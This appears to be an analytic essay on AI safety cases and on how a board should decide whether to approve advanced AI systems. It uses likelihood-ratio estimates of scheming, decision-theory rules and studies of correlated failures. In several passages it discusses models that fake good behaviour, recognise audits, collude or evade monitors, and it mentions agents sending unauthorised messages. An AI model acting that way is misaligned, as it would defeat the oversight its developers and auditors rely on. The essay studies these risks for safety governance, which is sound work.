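The simplest argument, called inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it had plenty of computing power and nobody was watching it. To support this, a red team, a group that looks for ways to make a system do harm, lists strategies that the system or its users might try. The team then picks easier tasks that any system capable of those strategies could also do, and developers train the system to do them. If the system still fails at these tasks, it probably can't carry out the strategies. The argument is weaker if users might think of a strategy the red team missed.

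In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe the system could otherwise cause. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer makes a stronger claim about the model, that it could cause a catastrophe but won't because it reliably behaves as intended. The last kind is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers to judge whether another system is safe. The developer first has to show that these advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers.

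Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these four kinds of argument in order as systems become more capable. None of the sixteen example arguments they rated got full marks on all three criteria: how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for very powerful systems.

A board considering a system that is able to take over can't use an inability argument. A deference argument is also of little use until someone has shown that the advisers are trustworthy. So a company choosing between debate, a constitution and staged temptations is largely choosing the basis for its trustworthiness argument.

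### Outline of a case that a model can be trusted

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a research agent for a year. Its trustworthiness case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model could cause a catastrophe only by breaking the company's rules | An analysis of how each catastrophe could happen | The list of catastrophes is complete |
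| It follows the rules in tests | Audits, including some that its trainers never saw | The tests cover the situations that matter |
| It would follow them in situations the tests missed | Results on tasks unlike its training, and a search for rare inputs that make it misbehave | Real use is not much stranger than the tests |
| It is not waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave | Inspection of its internal activity by auditors who have found planted objectives in other models | An accidental objective is as easy to find as a planted one |
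| None of this will change during the year | No further training, and monitoring of the model in use | Staff would notice a change and act on it |

The fourth claim is the hardest to support. A model that was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would pass most of the tests behind the second and third claims, so those tests can't establish the fourth. Clymer and colleagues discuss two other ways to support it. Developers could show directly that the model is unlikely to be faking good behaviour, or they could work out from its internal activity whether it represents its actions as harmful. They think either would probably need fundamental research advances.

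Anthropic made some progress on this by inspecting Mythos 5's internal activity, but it is much easier to find a sign of awareness after a model has misbehaved than to show that the sign would appear every time.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, two safety researchers and a lawyer at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is taken out of service. The AI versions mostly concern a finished model that is about to be released. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe includes test results, but also the decisions engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. In many AI cases, the argument is closer to saying that developers looked for problems at the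 end and didn't find any.

This criticism matters for choosing between proposals because a company writing a case for release has already chosen its alignment approach and finished the training. If it started the case before training, it would have to explain why it expected the approach to produce a safe model, much as in Hubinger's training stories. British safety law generally requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they may have to explain why they didn't use a safer alternative. An AI board could likewise ask a company why it rejected each of the other approaches.

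Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers build their arguments. One published framework links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The same omission would be serious in the outline above, because a clean audit supports the fourth claim only if there is some reason to think the model didn't recognise that it was being audited.

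Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what people already wanted to believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

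Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest using both. Independent experts would write a case that the AI system is dangerous, and evaluators would hear the two sides as if the system were on trial. Ord suggested something similar for the atomic bomb project. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason to find out why they did, but an opposing case still seems worth having when the company that writes the safety case stands to gain billions from approval.

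A safety case that started earlier and covered the whole life of a model would better record the developers' choices. But it would still rely heavily on tests of the finished model, because starting earlier would not give AI developers the theory of training they lack.

### Who has to prove what

A safety case requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough, rather than requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. NASA's managers reversed this burden the night before the Challenger disaster.

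Australia's medicines regulator has told developers of general-purpose chatbots either to prevent people from seeking health support through their products or to demonstrate that the products are safe for that use, according to *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026). Williams and colleagues propose a standard for this demonstration. A developer would describe the values it wants the model to have, how it trains the model towards them, and how it supervises the model in use. It would then argue that together these are consistent with good outcomes, and support the argument with evidence from before and after release.

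The idea comes from biological plausibility, the expectation that the maker of a health product can explain how it works as well as show that it does. A plausible explanation is reasonable to ask for when regulators can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful, but it would be much too little on its own for an AI system that might take over.

When the evidence is poor, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose a board will accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.01% to 5%. The board should refuse if the developer has to prove that the risk is acceptable, and approve if critics have to prove that it isn't. The burden can also favour the wrong proposal, because an approach that researchers have tested for years is easier to defend on paper than a new one, even if most of the tests reveal little about more capable systems.

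It also matters who decides whether the developer has met the burden of proof, because the burden does little to restrain a company that can declare its own proof sufficient. An older comment in Greenblatt's collection of short posts, *ryan greenblatt s shortform*, predicted that any case Anthropic made about misalignment would come down to what its own leaders considered reasonable.

### The evidence dilemma

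People making decisions about AI face an evidence dilemma, because they have to act either before they have good evidence or after it may be too late to use it. A safety rule written in 2023 might have focused on what chatbots said and missed the agents that caused trouble in 2026. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives two more reasons not to stop too early. Safety work may achieve less before the most dangerous systems are close, and a pause would prevent people from learning when the critical period will come. The paper recommends restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

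A restriction imposed late may not take effect in time. If a safety case fails only once a system is nearly able to take over, the company, its auditors and the government would need to react much faster than OpenAI did to its agents' unauthorised messages. But if the board demands a safety case long before then, the developer may reasonably answer that it can't yet say what the dangerous system will be like.

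### Greenblatt's calculation

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, estimated how likely companies were to make a very strong safety case for an AI system that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. He thought they had less than a 20% chance of making one if they built such a system within four years.

Greenblatt's standard is a total existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) of at most 0.25% over the lifetime of the company. To meet it, the company would have to show, among other things, that its model is very unlikely to be scheming. In a hopeful scenario where the model's design, its behaviour and studies of stand-in models all give reassuring results, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming to about 3%. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out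 that well.

In odds, 3% is 3 to 97 and 0.25% is 0.25 to 99.75, so the further evidence would need a likelihood ratio of

(3/97) / (0.25/99.75) ≈ 12

in favour of safety. Greenblatt writes 13. The model could supply this by passing three more independent tests with a ratio of 3 each, or twenty-seven with a ratio of 1.1. All of these would have to be new evidence, because he has already counted the reassuring results that brought the figure down to 3%. Someone who started from Carlsmith's 25% would need a combined ratio of about 133 to reach 0.25%.

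The result depends heavily on the two percentages. This table shows the further likelihood ratio a company would need under different assumptions:

| Probability of scheming after the first evidence | To reach 0.25% | To reach 1% | To reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 12 | 3.1 | None needed |
| 1.5% | 6.1 | 1.5 | None needed |
| 0.75% | 3.0 | None needed | None needed |

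Greenblatt doubts that other well-regarded experts would be confident of ruling out scheming, even if they were two to four times as optimistic as he is. This is because a company would still need a threefold update even with a fourfold difference in the starting estimate, as the last two rows show.

The threshold makes an even bigger difference. Greenblatt guessed that, given common moral views, a company could accept a 0.25% risk without delaying further. For comparison, he notes that about 0.7% of the world's people die each year, and he has some sympathy for a limit of 1%. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, a 0.25% risk would mean 20 million expected deaths, which Kent would not have accepted for a particle collider. At a limit of 5%, the favourable evidence would already be enough to deal with scheming, but the expected deaths would be 400 million.

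The calculation also assumes that every scheming model would cause a catastrophe. If only half would, a 3% chance of scheming would mean a 1.5% risk, and the company would need a ratio of about 6. But the 0.25% allowance must also cover other dangers, including theft of the model and insiders who use it to seize power. If only half of that allowance were available for scheming, the required ratio would rise to about 25. Greenblatt considers theft a serious obstacle in itself, because he thinks a company would need security good enough to stop the most capable governments.

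The four-year limit also matters, because more time might bring a new and much stronger kind of evidence. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn within four years to translate a model fully into terms people could understand. He also estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could add the equivalent of about six years of safety work, but five of those would come from systems that made research ten times as fast. A company would need a safety case for those systems before it could rely on their work, which brings back the problem of moving up one step at a time.

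A system can lack a strong safety case and still probably be safe. Greenblatt points out that there could be an 80% chance that scheming isn't a problem even though nobody can tell whether they are in that 80%. A board that insists on a strong case may therefore reject a system that would have been safe.

### The dispute over approval by safety case

By November 2026 many people in the AI industry wanted to slow down, and one popular plan was to make approval depend on a safety case. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model would not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project.

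Westover mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects they would usually give in and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". With no clear standard, auditors could also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

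Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, likewise argues that companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra works at METR, which might well do some of the auditing, so the warning carries more weight than it would from someone with no stake in the matter. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimates that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. By that estimate, a company that relied on one of them could hardly claim a 99.9% chance of success.

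Westover also thinks that approval by safety case would act too late, even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Slowing down may take longer than expected, so companies should start before the danger is close. Someone might also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, even if the company never deployed it. Other companies and countries are more likely to believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later. And if bad results can block a release, companies have a reason to avoid tests that might produce them.

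Several of these points have good replies. Hubinger favours blocking the use of new models inside the company, and elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, report that he mostly discusses this as part of a regime based on risk assessment. This would take effect earlier than a block on public release, since a company could not use an unapproved model to help build the next one. A safety case begun before training, as safety engineers recommend, would take effect even earlier.

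A safety case can also cover security. Under the method Clymer and colleagues propose, a developer must justify any assumption that its models are safe from theft. That alone wouldn't protect research secrets, but auditors could require the case to cover them too. Auditors could also reject any case that lacked the most revealing tests, so that a company would gain nothing by skipping them.

The objection about pressure is harder to answer. If nobody can make a compelling case, honest auditors should refuse every dangerous model, and the result would be close to the slowdown Westover wants. But this depends on auditors actually refusing under pressure. Westover prefers simple restrictions, such as a waiting period or a compute cap, partly because they need less judgement. Companies would lobby against those too, but it is easier to check whether a company has waited six months than whether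 an argument is sound.

Simple restrictions also have a weakness, because they treat careful and careless companies alike. If approval depends on the strength of the safety case, a company that finds a better alignment approach can move sooner, so it has a reason to look for one. A waiting period gives no such reward and doesn't help a board choose between approaches. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats progress in safety research, risk evaluation and restraint on development as separate requirements for safety. Westover accepts that risk assessment should help set the pace of development but objects to making it the only means of slowing development.

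Some defenders of risk assessment don't want it to be the only way of slowing AI development either. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists risk assessment as the first of Amodei's five principles for legislation and a speed limit as another.

A flawed safety case can still be useful because the developer has to write down its assumptions, which lets people notice when one fails. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the assumptions after approving a system, and to revoke approval as soon as new evidence undermines the case. If OpenAI had written before its July test that the agents couldn't communicate with one another, the messages its staff had already found would have refuted the claim and given them a clear reason to stop. The details of a safety case, like those of the American reactor study of 1975, can be useful even if the overall estimate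 is wrong.

Writing a case can also help a board choose between proposals. If two companies had to support the same top claim, the board could see that one relied on a judge the model might fool and the other on examples the model might recognise as tests. Greenblatt is sceptical that companies would stop if they couldn't make a strong case, but he sees value in work that shows which safety techniques are most effective or that produces clear evidence of danger. Both kinds of work can help a board that can't yet prove any approach is safe.

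Cotra wants outside investigators to focus for now on producing such evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same methods, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could draw their own conclusions and see which evaluators are too friendly to the companies that give them access. Publication would at least partly remedy this favouritism, though trade secrets will limit what investigators can publish.

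A flawed safety case could do harm by making people relax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would otherwise deploy ten dangerous models and that auditors stop three of them. The approvals might lead companies and governments to drop other precautions, making each of the remaining seven more dangerous. The audits would still reduce the expected number of catastrophes if the danger from each model rose by less than 43%, since 10/7 is about 1.43. If auditors stopped only one of the ten, the limit would fall to about 11%.

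The two sides therefore disagree largely about how many dangerous models auditors would stop, and researchers could start to measure this. They could train stand-in models with known faults, have a team write the most persuasive safety case possible for each, and mix these with cases for sound models. If auditors working to a realistic deadline approved nearly all the faulty models, Westover's fear would be justified even for models much easier to judge than advanced AI.

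## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Board members who have read the same safety case may still disagree about how likely a system is to stay safe. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when this happens, only some of which require an agreed probability. Different rules can lead to different choices.

Suppose a board can approve proposal A, approve proposal B, or wait. Proposal A would train a much more capable system in one step. Proposal B would take a smaller step and give the system less access to the outside world, so the system would be less useful but a failure would do less damage. The main uncertainty is whether the good conduct developers have seen in weaker models will carry over to the new one. The losses in this table are invented and cover harm from the system, benefits people would go without, and the danger from rivals who go ahead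 anyway.

| Option | Loss if good conduct carries over | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 1 | 40 |
| Proposal B | 5 | 15 |
| Wait | 8 | 12 |

The figures for waiting leave out the value of information, meaning whatever the board might gain by learning more before it decides.

The board can start by discarding any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost everyone accepts this step. The board would discard a proposal with losses of 6 and 20, for example, because B does better in both cases. It would keep A, B and waiting. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one.

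### Expected loss

The expected loss of an option is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the board thinks there is a 90% chance that good conduct carries over, then

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9

B: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.0

Wait: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 = 8.4

and A is the best choice. To see how much this depends on the 90%, call the chance p. The expected losses are then 40 − 39p for A, 15 − 10p for B and 12 − 4p for waiting. Waiting and B are equally good when p is 50%, and B and A are equally good when p is 25/29, or about 86%. So waiting is best below 50%, B is best between 50% and about 86%, and A is best above that.

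One objection is that nobody has a good basis for choosing p. Dominitz and Manski call it "incredible certitude" when conclusions rest on strong assumptions without credible support, and they count a poorly grounded probability as one of those assumptions. The 90% here seems poorly grounded, since no experiment has tested whether an AI that behaves well would still do so once it had real power.

But the board only needs to know which range p falls in. Members who put it at 60%, 70% and 80% disagree about the probability but should all vote for B. If one member says 80% and another says 95%, they know their disagreement affects the choice, and they can look for evidence that bears on it.

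Disagreement about the losses is harder to deal with. If the loss from a failure of A is 400 instead of 40, A is the best choice only when p is above about 99%. Someone who gives weight to future generations might easily use the larger figure, so two people who both accept the 90% could still disagree about whether to choose A.

### The smallest worst loss

A more cautious rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. Economists call it maximin when they count gains and minimax when they count losses. The worst losses are 40 for A, 15 for B and 12 for waiting, so by this rule the board should wait.

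Under this rule, the board would have to wait even if it had excellent reasons to put p at 99.9%, where the expected loss is about 8 from waiting and about 1 from A. Small differences can also change the choice. If reckless rivals raised the worst loss from waiting to 16, the board would have to choose B instead.

*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) studies a related problem in economics, where officials have only rough estimates of a policy's effects. It gives conditions under which doing nothing is the only choice that minimises the worst loss. But in its simple models, a cautious rule that acts on the estimates but allows for their errors does much better than doing nothing in most cases, and its worst loss is often close to the minimum. Proposal B is like this rule. Its worst loss is 3 more than that of waiting, but it saves 3 if good conduct carries over.

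Defenders of minimax can answer that they intend it for people who have no usable probability, and that someone with strong evidence for 99.9% should use that evidence. This is a good answer, but it limits the rule to complete ignorance, and a board that has read years of test results usually knows something about the probabilities.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret also does not use probabilities, but it compares options by their regret, which is the loss from an option minus the smallest loss available to the board in the same case. The smallest loss is 1, from A, if good conduct carries over, and 12, from waiting, if it doesn't.

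| Option | Regret if good conduct carries over | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Proposal B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 7 | 0 | 7 |

B has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best option in either case. The rule is appealing because it counts missed benefits as well as disasters, and so doesn't automatically favour doing the least.

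The main weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes abandoning this kind of system for good, with a loss of 25 if good conduct would have carried over and 5 if it wouldn't. The smallest available loss in the second case is now 5, so the maximum regrets become 35 for A, 10 for B, 7 for waiting and 24 for abandonment. Under this rule, the board would now wait instead of choosing B, even though the losses from B and waiting haven't changed and the rule doesn't pick abandonment.

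I find it hard to see why adding a new option should change how the board ranks two others, even if the new option shows that people could have avoided more of the loss. Letting it change the ranking also allows people to manipulate the result by adding options.

A board can at least settle its list of options before anyone calculates regrets, and then check whether its choice changes when it adds or removes an option.

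This rule also favours B only if B's failure would be survivable. If good conduct doesn't carry over and the system from B takes control anyway, B's loss might also be 40. A would then be at least as good as B in both cases, and the board could discard B. Between A and waiting, minimax regret and minimax loss both favour waiting, while expected loss favours A only if p is above 80%. A developer who offers a compromise should therefore explain why its failure would be less damaging, as well as why it is less likely.

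### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, starts from hundreds or thousands of cases, while all the rules above start from a short list. Analysts use a computer model to test each option in many possible futures, record where it meets its goals and where it fails, and look for conditions the failures share. People then discuss whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about, and change the options to cope with them.

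The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, used this approach to compare ways of operating the reservoirs Lake Powell and Lake Mead after existing rules expire in 2026. It had invested since 2004 in better forecasts of the river's flow, with limited success. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) adds that earlier probability forecasts had understated the risks and contributed to poor protection against drought. The bureau therefore tested its options in 1,200 futures and looked for robustness, which it defines as performing acceptably well across a broad range of conditions.

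One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, slightly higher than the minimum its dam needs to generate power. The table gives flows and cuts in millions of acre-feet a year. One million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.

| Option | Largest planned cut to downstream users | 20-year average flow at or below which Lake Powell would probably fall too low | Futures in which it never did |
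|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 18.6 | 20% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 13.1 | 25% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 13.9 | 24% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 9.0 | 87% |

The flow averaged 12.7 million acre-feet over the 20 years to 2025, so the first three options would probably fail even if the next 20 years were only as dry as the last 20. People can learn this without agreeing on how likely a worse drought is.

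The two most robust options also had the largest cuts, so the analysis did not settle the choice. The states that share the river had not reached an agreement, and the draft named no preferred option. In August 2026 the government issued operating rules for only 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework for later decisions, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Both reservoirs had just reached record lows.

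Critics of the method point out that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities*, which also uses the Colorado as its example, warns that assumptions about the range of uncertain factors, and about whether they vary independently, could change which policy looks most robust. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports complaints that the bureau's flow estimates don't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. The figure "87% of futures" is a share of the futures tested, not a chance of success, and analysts could lower it by adding more dry futures. The flow at which an option fails depends less on which futures are included, so it is usually more useful.

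A board could apply the method to the invented choice by adding another uncertainty. Suppose the loss from waiting is 10 greater if a rival goes ahead, and the board can tolerate any loss up to 15. There are now four cases. A is tolerable in the two where good conduct carries over, waiting is tolerable in the two where the rival holds back, and B is tolerable in all four. But if the board can tolerate only 12, each option is tolerable in two cases, so the board can't choose by counting and would have to discuss which failures worry it most.

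The larger difficulty for AI is that nobody has a model that can predict a system's conduct from its training, whereas the bureau had a tested model of its river. Developers would have to estimate many of the outcomes by judgement. The exercise could still produce a list of warning signs that should make the board change its plan. That would fit the argument in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that regulators facing deep uncertainty need to be able to act early, expand their measures, and respond quickly as conditions change.

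### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying affordable protection. Governments adopted a version of this for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle of international law to AI. It argues that the threat to humanity could in theory require precautionary regulation because the scientific debate is unsettled, and it criticises opponents who treat the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for regulation.

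Suppose a monitoring system would add 0.5 to the loss from A whether or not A fails, but would reduce the loss from a failure by 10. Anyone who thinks the chance of failure is above 5% should want the monitoring. People who disagree about whether to approve A can therefore agree that A should have it.

The weak form is harder to apply when it depends on a probability threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a version for AI systems that might be able to suffer, in which people take precautions requiring fairly little money or effort once the probability is high enough. It objects that deep uncertainty may leave nobody confident about which side of the threshold a system is on. This matters less if the precautions really do require so little, since people then lose little by taking them unnecessarily. But the board would still have to decide whether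 to choose A, B or waiting.

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until the people who want to carry it out have shown that it is safe. Neither A nor B would pass, so the board would wait. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this form can forbid every option, because doing nothing has risks too. Here, waiting loses 12 if good conduct doesn't carry over, partly because a rival may build the dangerous system instead.

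Strong precaution makes more sense as a law or a treaty than as one company's policy. Waiting is less dangerous if every developer has to wait, and a government can require that while a company acting alone can't.

Another defence is that people understand some options much better than others. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that, if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the option with more unknowns. The paper applies this argument to minimax regret by adding one case to cover everything nobody has thought of, weighted by how seriously to take it.

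If the board compares only B and waiting, each has a maximum regret of 3, so the rule can't separate them. But if B could turn out 50 worse than waiting in some way that nobody has listed, and the board gives this case a weight of 0.1, the weighted regret is 5. That is more than 3, so the board should wait. The 50 and the 0.1 are guesses, and waiting could also bring unpleasant surprises from a rival's system. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when waiting would leave the world much as it is.

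### As low as reasonably practicable

A less absolute British rule requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is expected to save.

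The law sets no exact multiple, but suppose the board treats a sacrifice of three times the saving as grossly disproportionate. With p at 90%, moving from A to B sacrifices an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in benefits and saves an expected 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. The sacrifice is about 1.4 times the saving, so the board has to move to B. Moving from B to waiting sacrifices 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and saves 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The sacrifice is now nine times the saving, so the board can stop at B, although A has the lower expected loss.

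The rule still needs a probability, but it changes the thresholds for the decision. The board would wait if p were below 75%, choose B if p were between 75% and about 95%, and choose A only if p were higher.

A "reasonably practicable" test alone could let a developer accept a terrible risk if no good precautions exist. British regulators deal with this by also setting an upper limit on risk, above which they would not normally allow an activity whatever the precautions cost. For members of the public, the guideline is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A system with a 0.1% chance per year of killing everyone would expose each person to ten times that risk. Under this limit, a developer could not justify such a system by showing that every further safeguard was too expensive.

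### Combining approaches

A board may not have to rely on a single approach. It could require several safeguards, in the hope that one will work if the others fail. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three, as the flood at Fukushima defeated most of the backup generators. The common cause occurs 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the time. The three could also fail separately at the same moment, with a probability of about 0.08³, or 0.05%. The total is still about 2%, twenty times the figure for independent failures.

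Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, but halving the share of failures with a common cause would cut the total failure rate to about 1%.

The difference could change the board's decision. Suppose A relies on these three safeguards and its loss is 400 if they all fail. A's expected loss is about 1.4 if the failures are independent and about 9 with the common cause, while B's is about 5.

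### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to get versions of a program that failed independently by having separate teams write them. The versions would run together, and the system would use the majority answer. The method assumed that people working separately would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those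 of a program they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding errors gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

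Voting among three programs would still have helped, but far less than if the programs had failed independently. Based on the published counts, at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, while an average single program failed on about 700. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on only about one test in a million.

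The experiment used students and one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their narrower conclusion, that engineers shouldn't assume independence without evidence, seems hard to dispute. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

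The idea has attracted new interest because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Do alignment approaches fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques against seven possible problems, using theoretical arguments and published results. This table gives their judgements for four of the techniques, where "Yes" means that the problem could defeat the technique. Representation engineering means finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty and strengthening or weakening them.

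| Problem | Human ratings | AI ratings based on written principles | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
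| Training on a narrow bad habit causes wider misconduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training in good conduct carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that already trains on written principles would gain less from debate than it might expect, because the two methods share five of the seven problems. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because their weaknesses mostly differ. But all four techniques share the last problem, the uncertainty that separates the two columns of the board's loss table. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals, avoids it. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use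 them.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table could be disputed. They judge that debate can expose a model faking good behaviour, citing proofs that honest debaters can win. But honest answers in training don't rule out scheming. If that entry should be "yes", debate and representation engineering share two weaknesses instead of one. The table also doesn't show how likely each problem is, and a single shared problem could matter more than all the others if it is the most likely.

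They also argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and the company is choosing between two others to add. One also fails 10% of the time, but half of its failures coincide with those of the existing safeguard, so both would fail together 5% of the time. The other fails 30% of the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, so both would fail together only 3% of the time.

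Combining training methods also differs from combining programs that vote, because training on a constitution and then through debate produces one model, and the later training may weaken the effects of the earlier. Dung and Mai note that some techniques may be incompatible, because debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its good conduct together, while most companies teach the abilities first. A separate monitor that can stop the model is closer to a true backup, provided it doesn't share the model's flaws or collude with it.

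Developers could measure some of this overlap with stand-in models, much as Knight and Leveson did with programs. Suppose they build 200 models with different planted faults, and each of two safeguards misses 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the safeguards should have about two misses in common. If they have 12 in common, developers should not multiply the two failure rates when they estimate the risk. The test can't cover faults that nobody knows how to plant, but it would show whether two safeguards that look different catch different faults.

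## Whether to wait for better evidence

The invented example of a board choosing between proposal A, proposal B and waiting ignored what the board might learn while waiting. With a 90% chance that good conduct carries over to the new system, A had the smallest expected loss, at 4.9. If better evidence is coming, A might no longer have the smallest expected loss.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a test could show for certain whether good conduct carries over. There is a 90% chance that the board would learn that it does, approve A and lose 1. Otherwise the board would wait and lose 12. The expected loss with the test is

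0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1

The difference, 4.9 − 2.1 = 2.8, is the value of information. It is the most the board should give up to get the test, including any loss from delay. If each month of delay adds 0.3 to the loss, the board could wait about nine months before the delay outweighed the value of the test.

Real tests are worth less. Suppose a system passes 90% of the time if good conduct carries over and half the time if it doesn't. A pass raises the board's probability to 94%, so it approves A. A fail lowers it to 64%, where B is the best choice. Adding up the four possible outcomes gives

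0.81 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 ≈ 4.0

This test is worth about 0.9, or three months of delay.

A test has no value for a decision if no result would change that decision. If an unsafe system usually recognises the test and so would pass 88% of the time, a fail lowers the board's probability only from 90% to 88%. A is still the best choice at 88%, so the board shouldn't wait for this test.

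The value of a perfect test also depends on the starting probability. It is highest, about 3.9, when the board puts the chance at 86% and rates A and B equally. At 99% it is only about 0.3. Two members who would both approve A today can therefore disagree about whether to wait.

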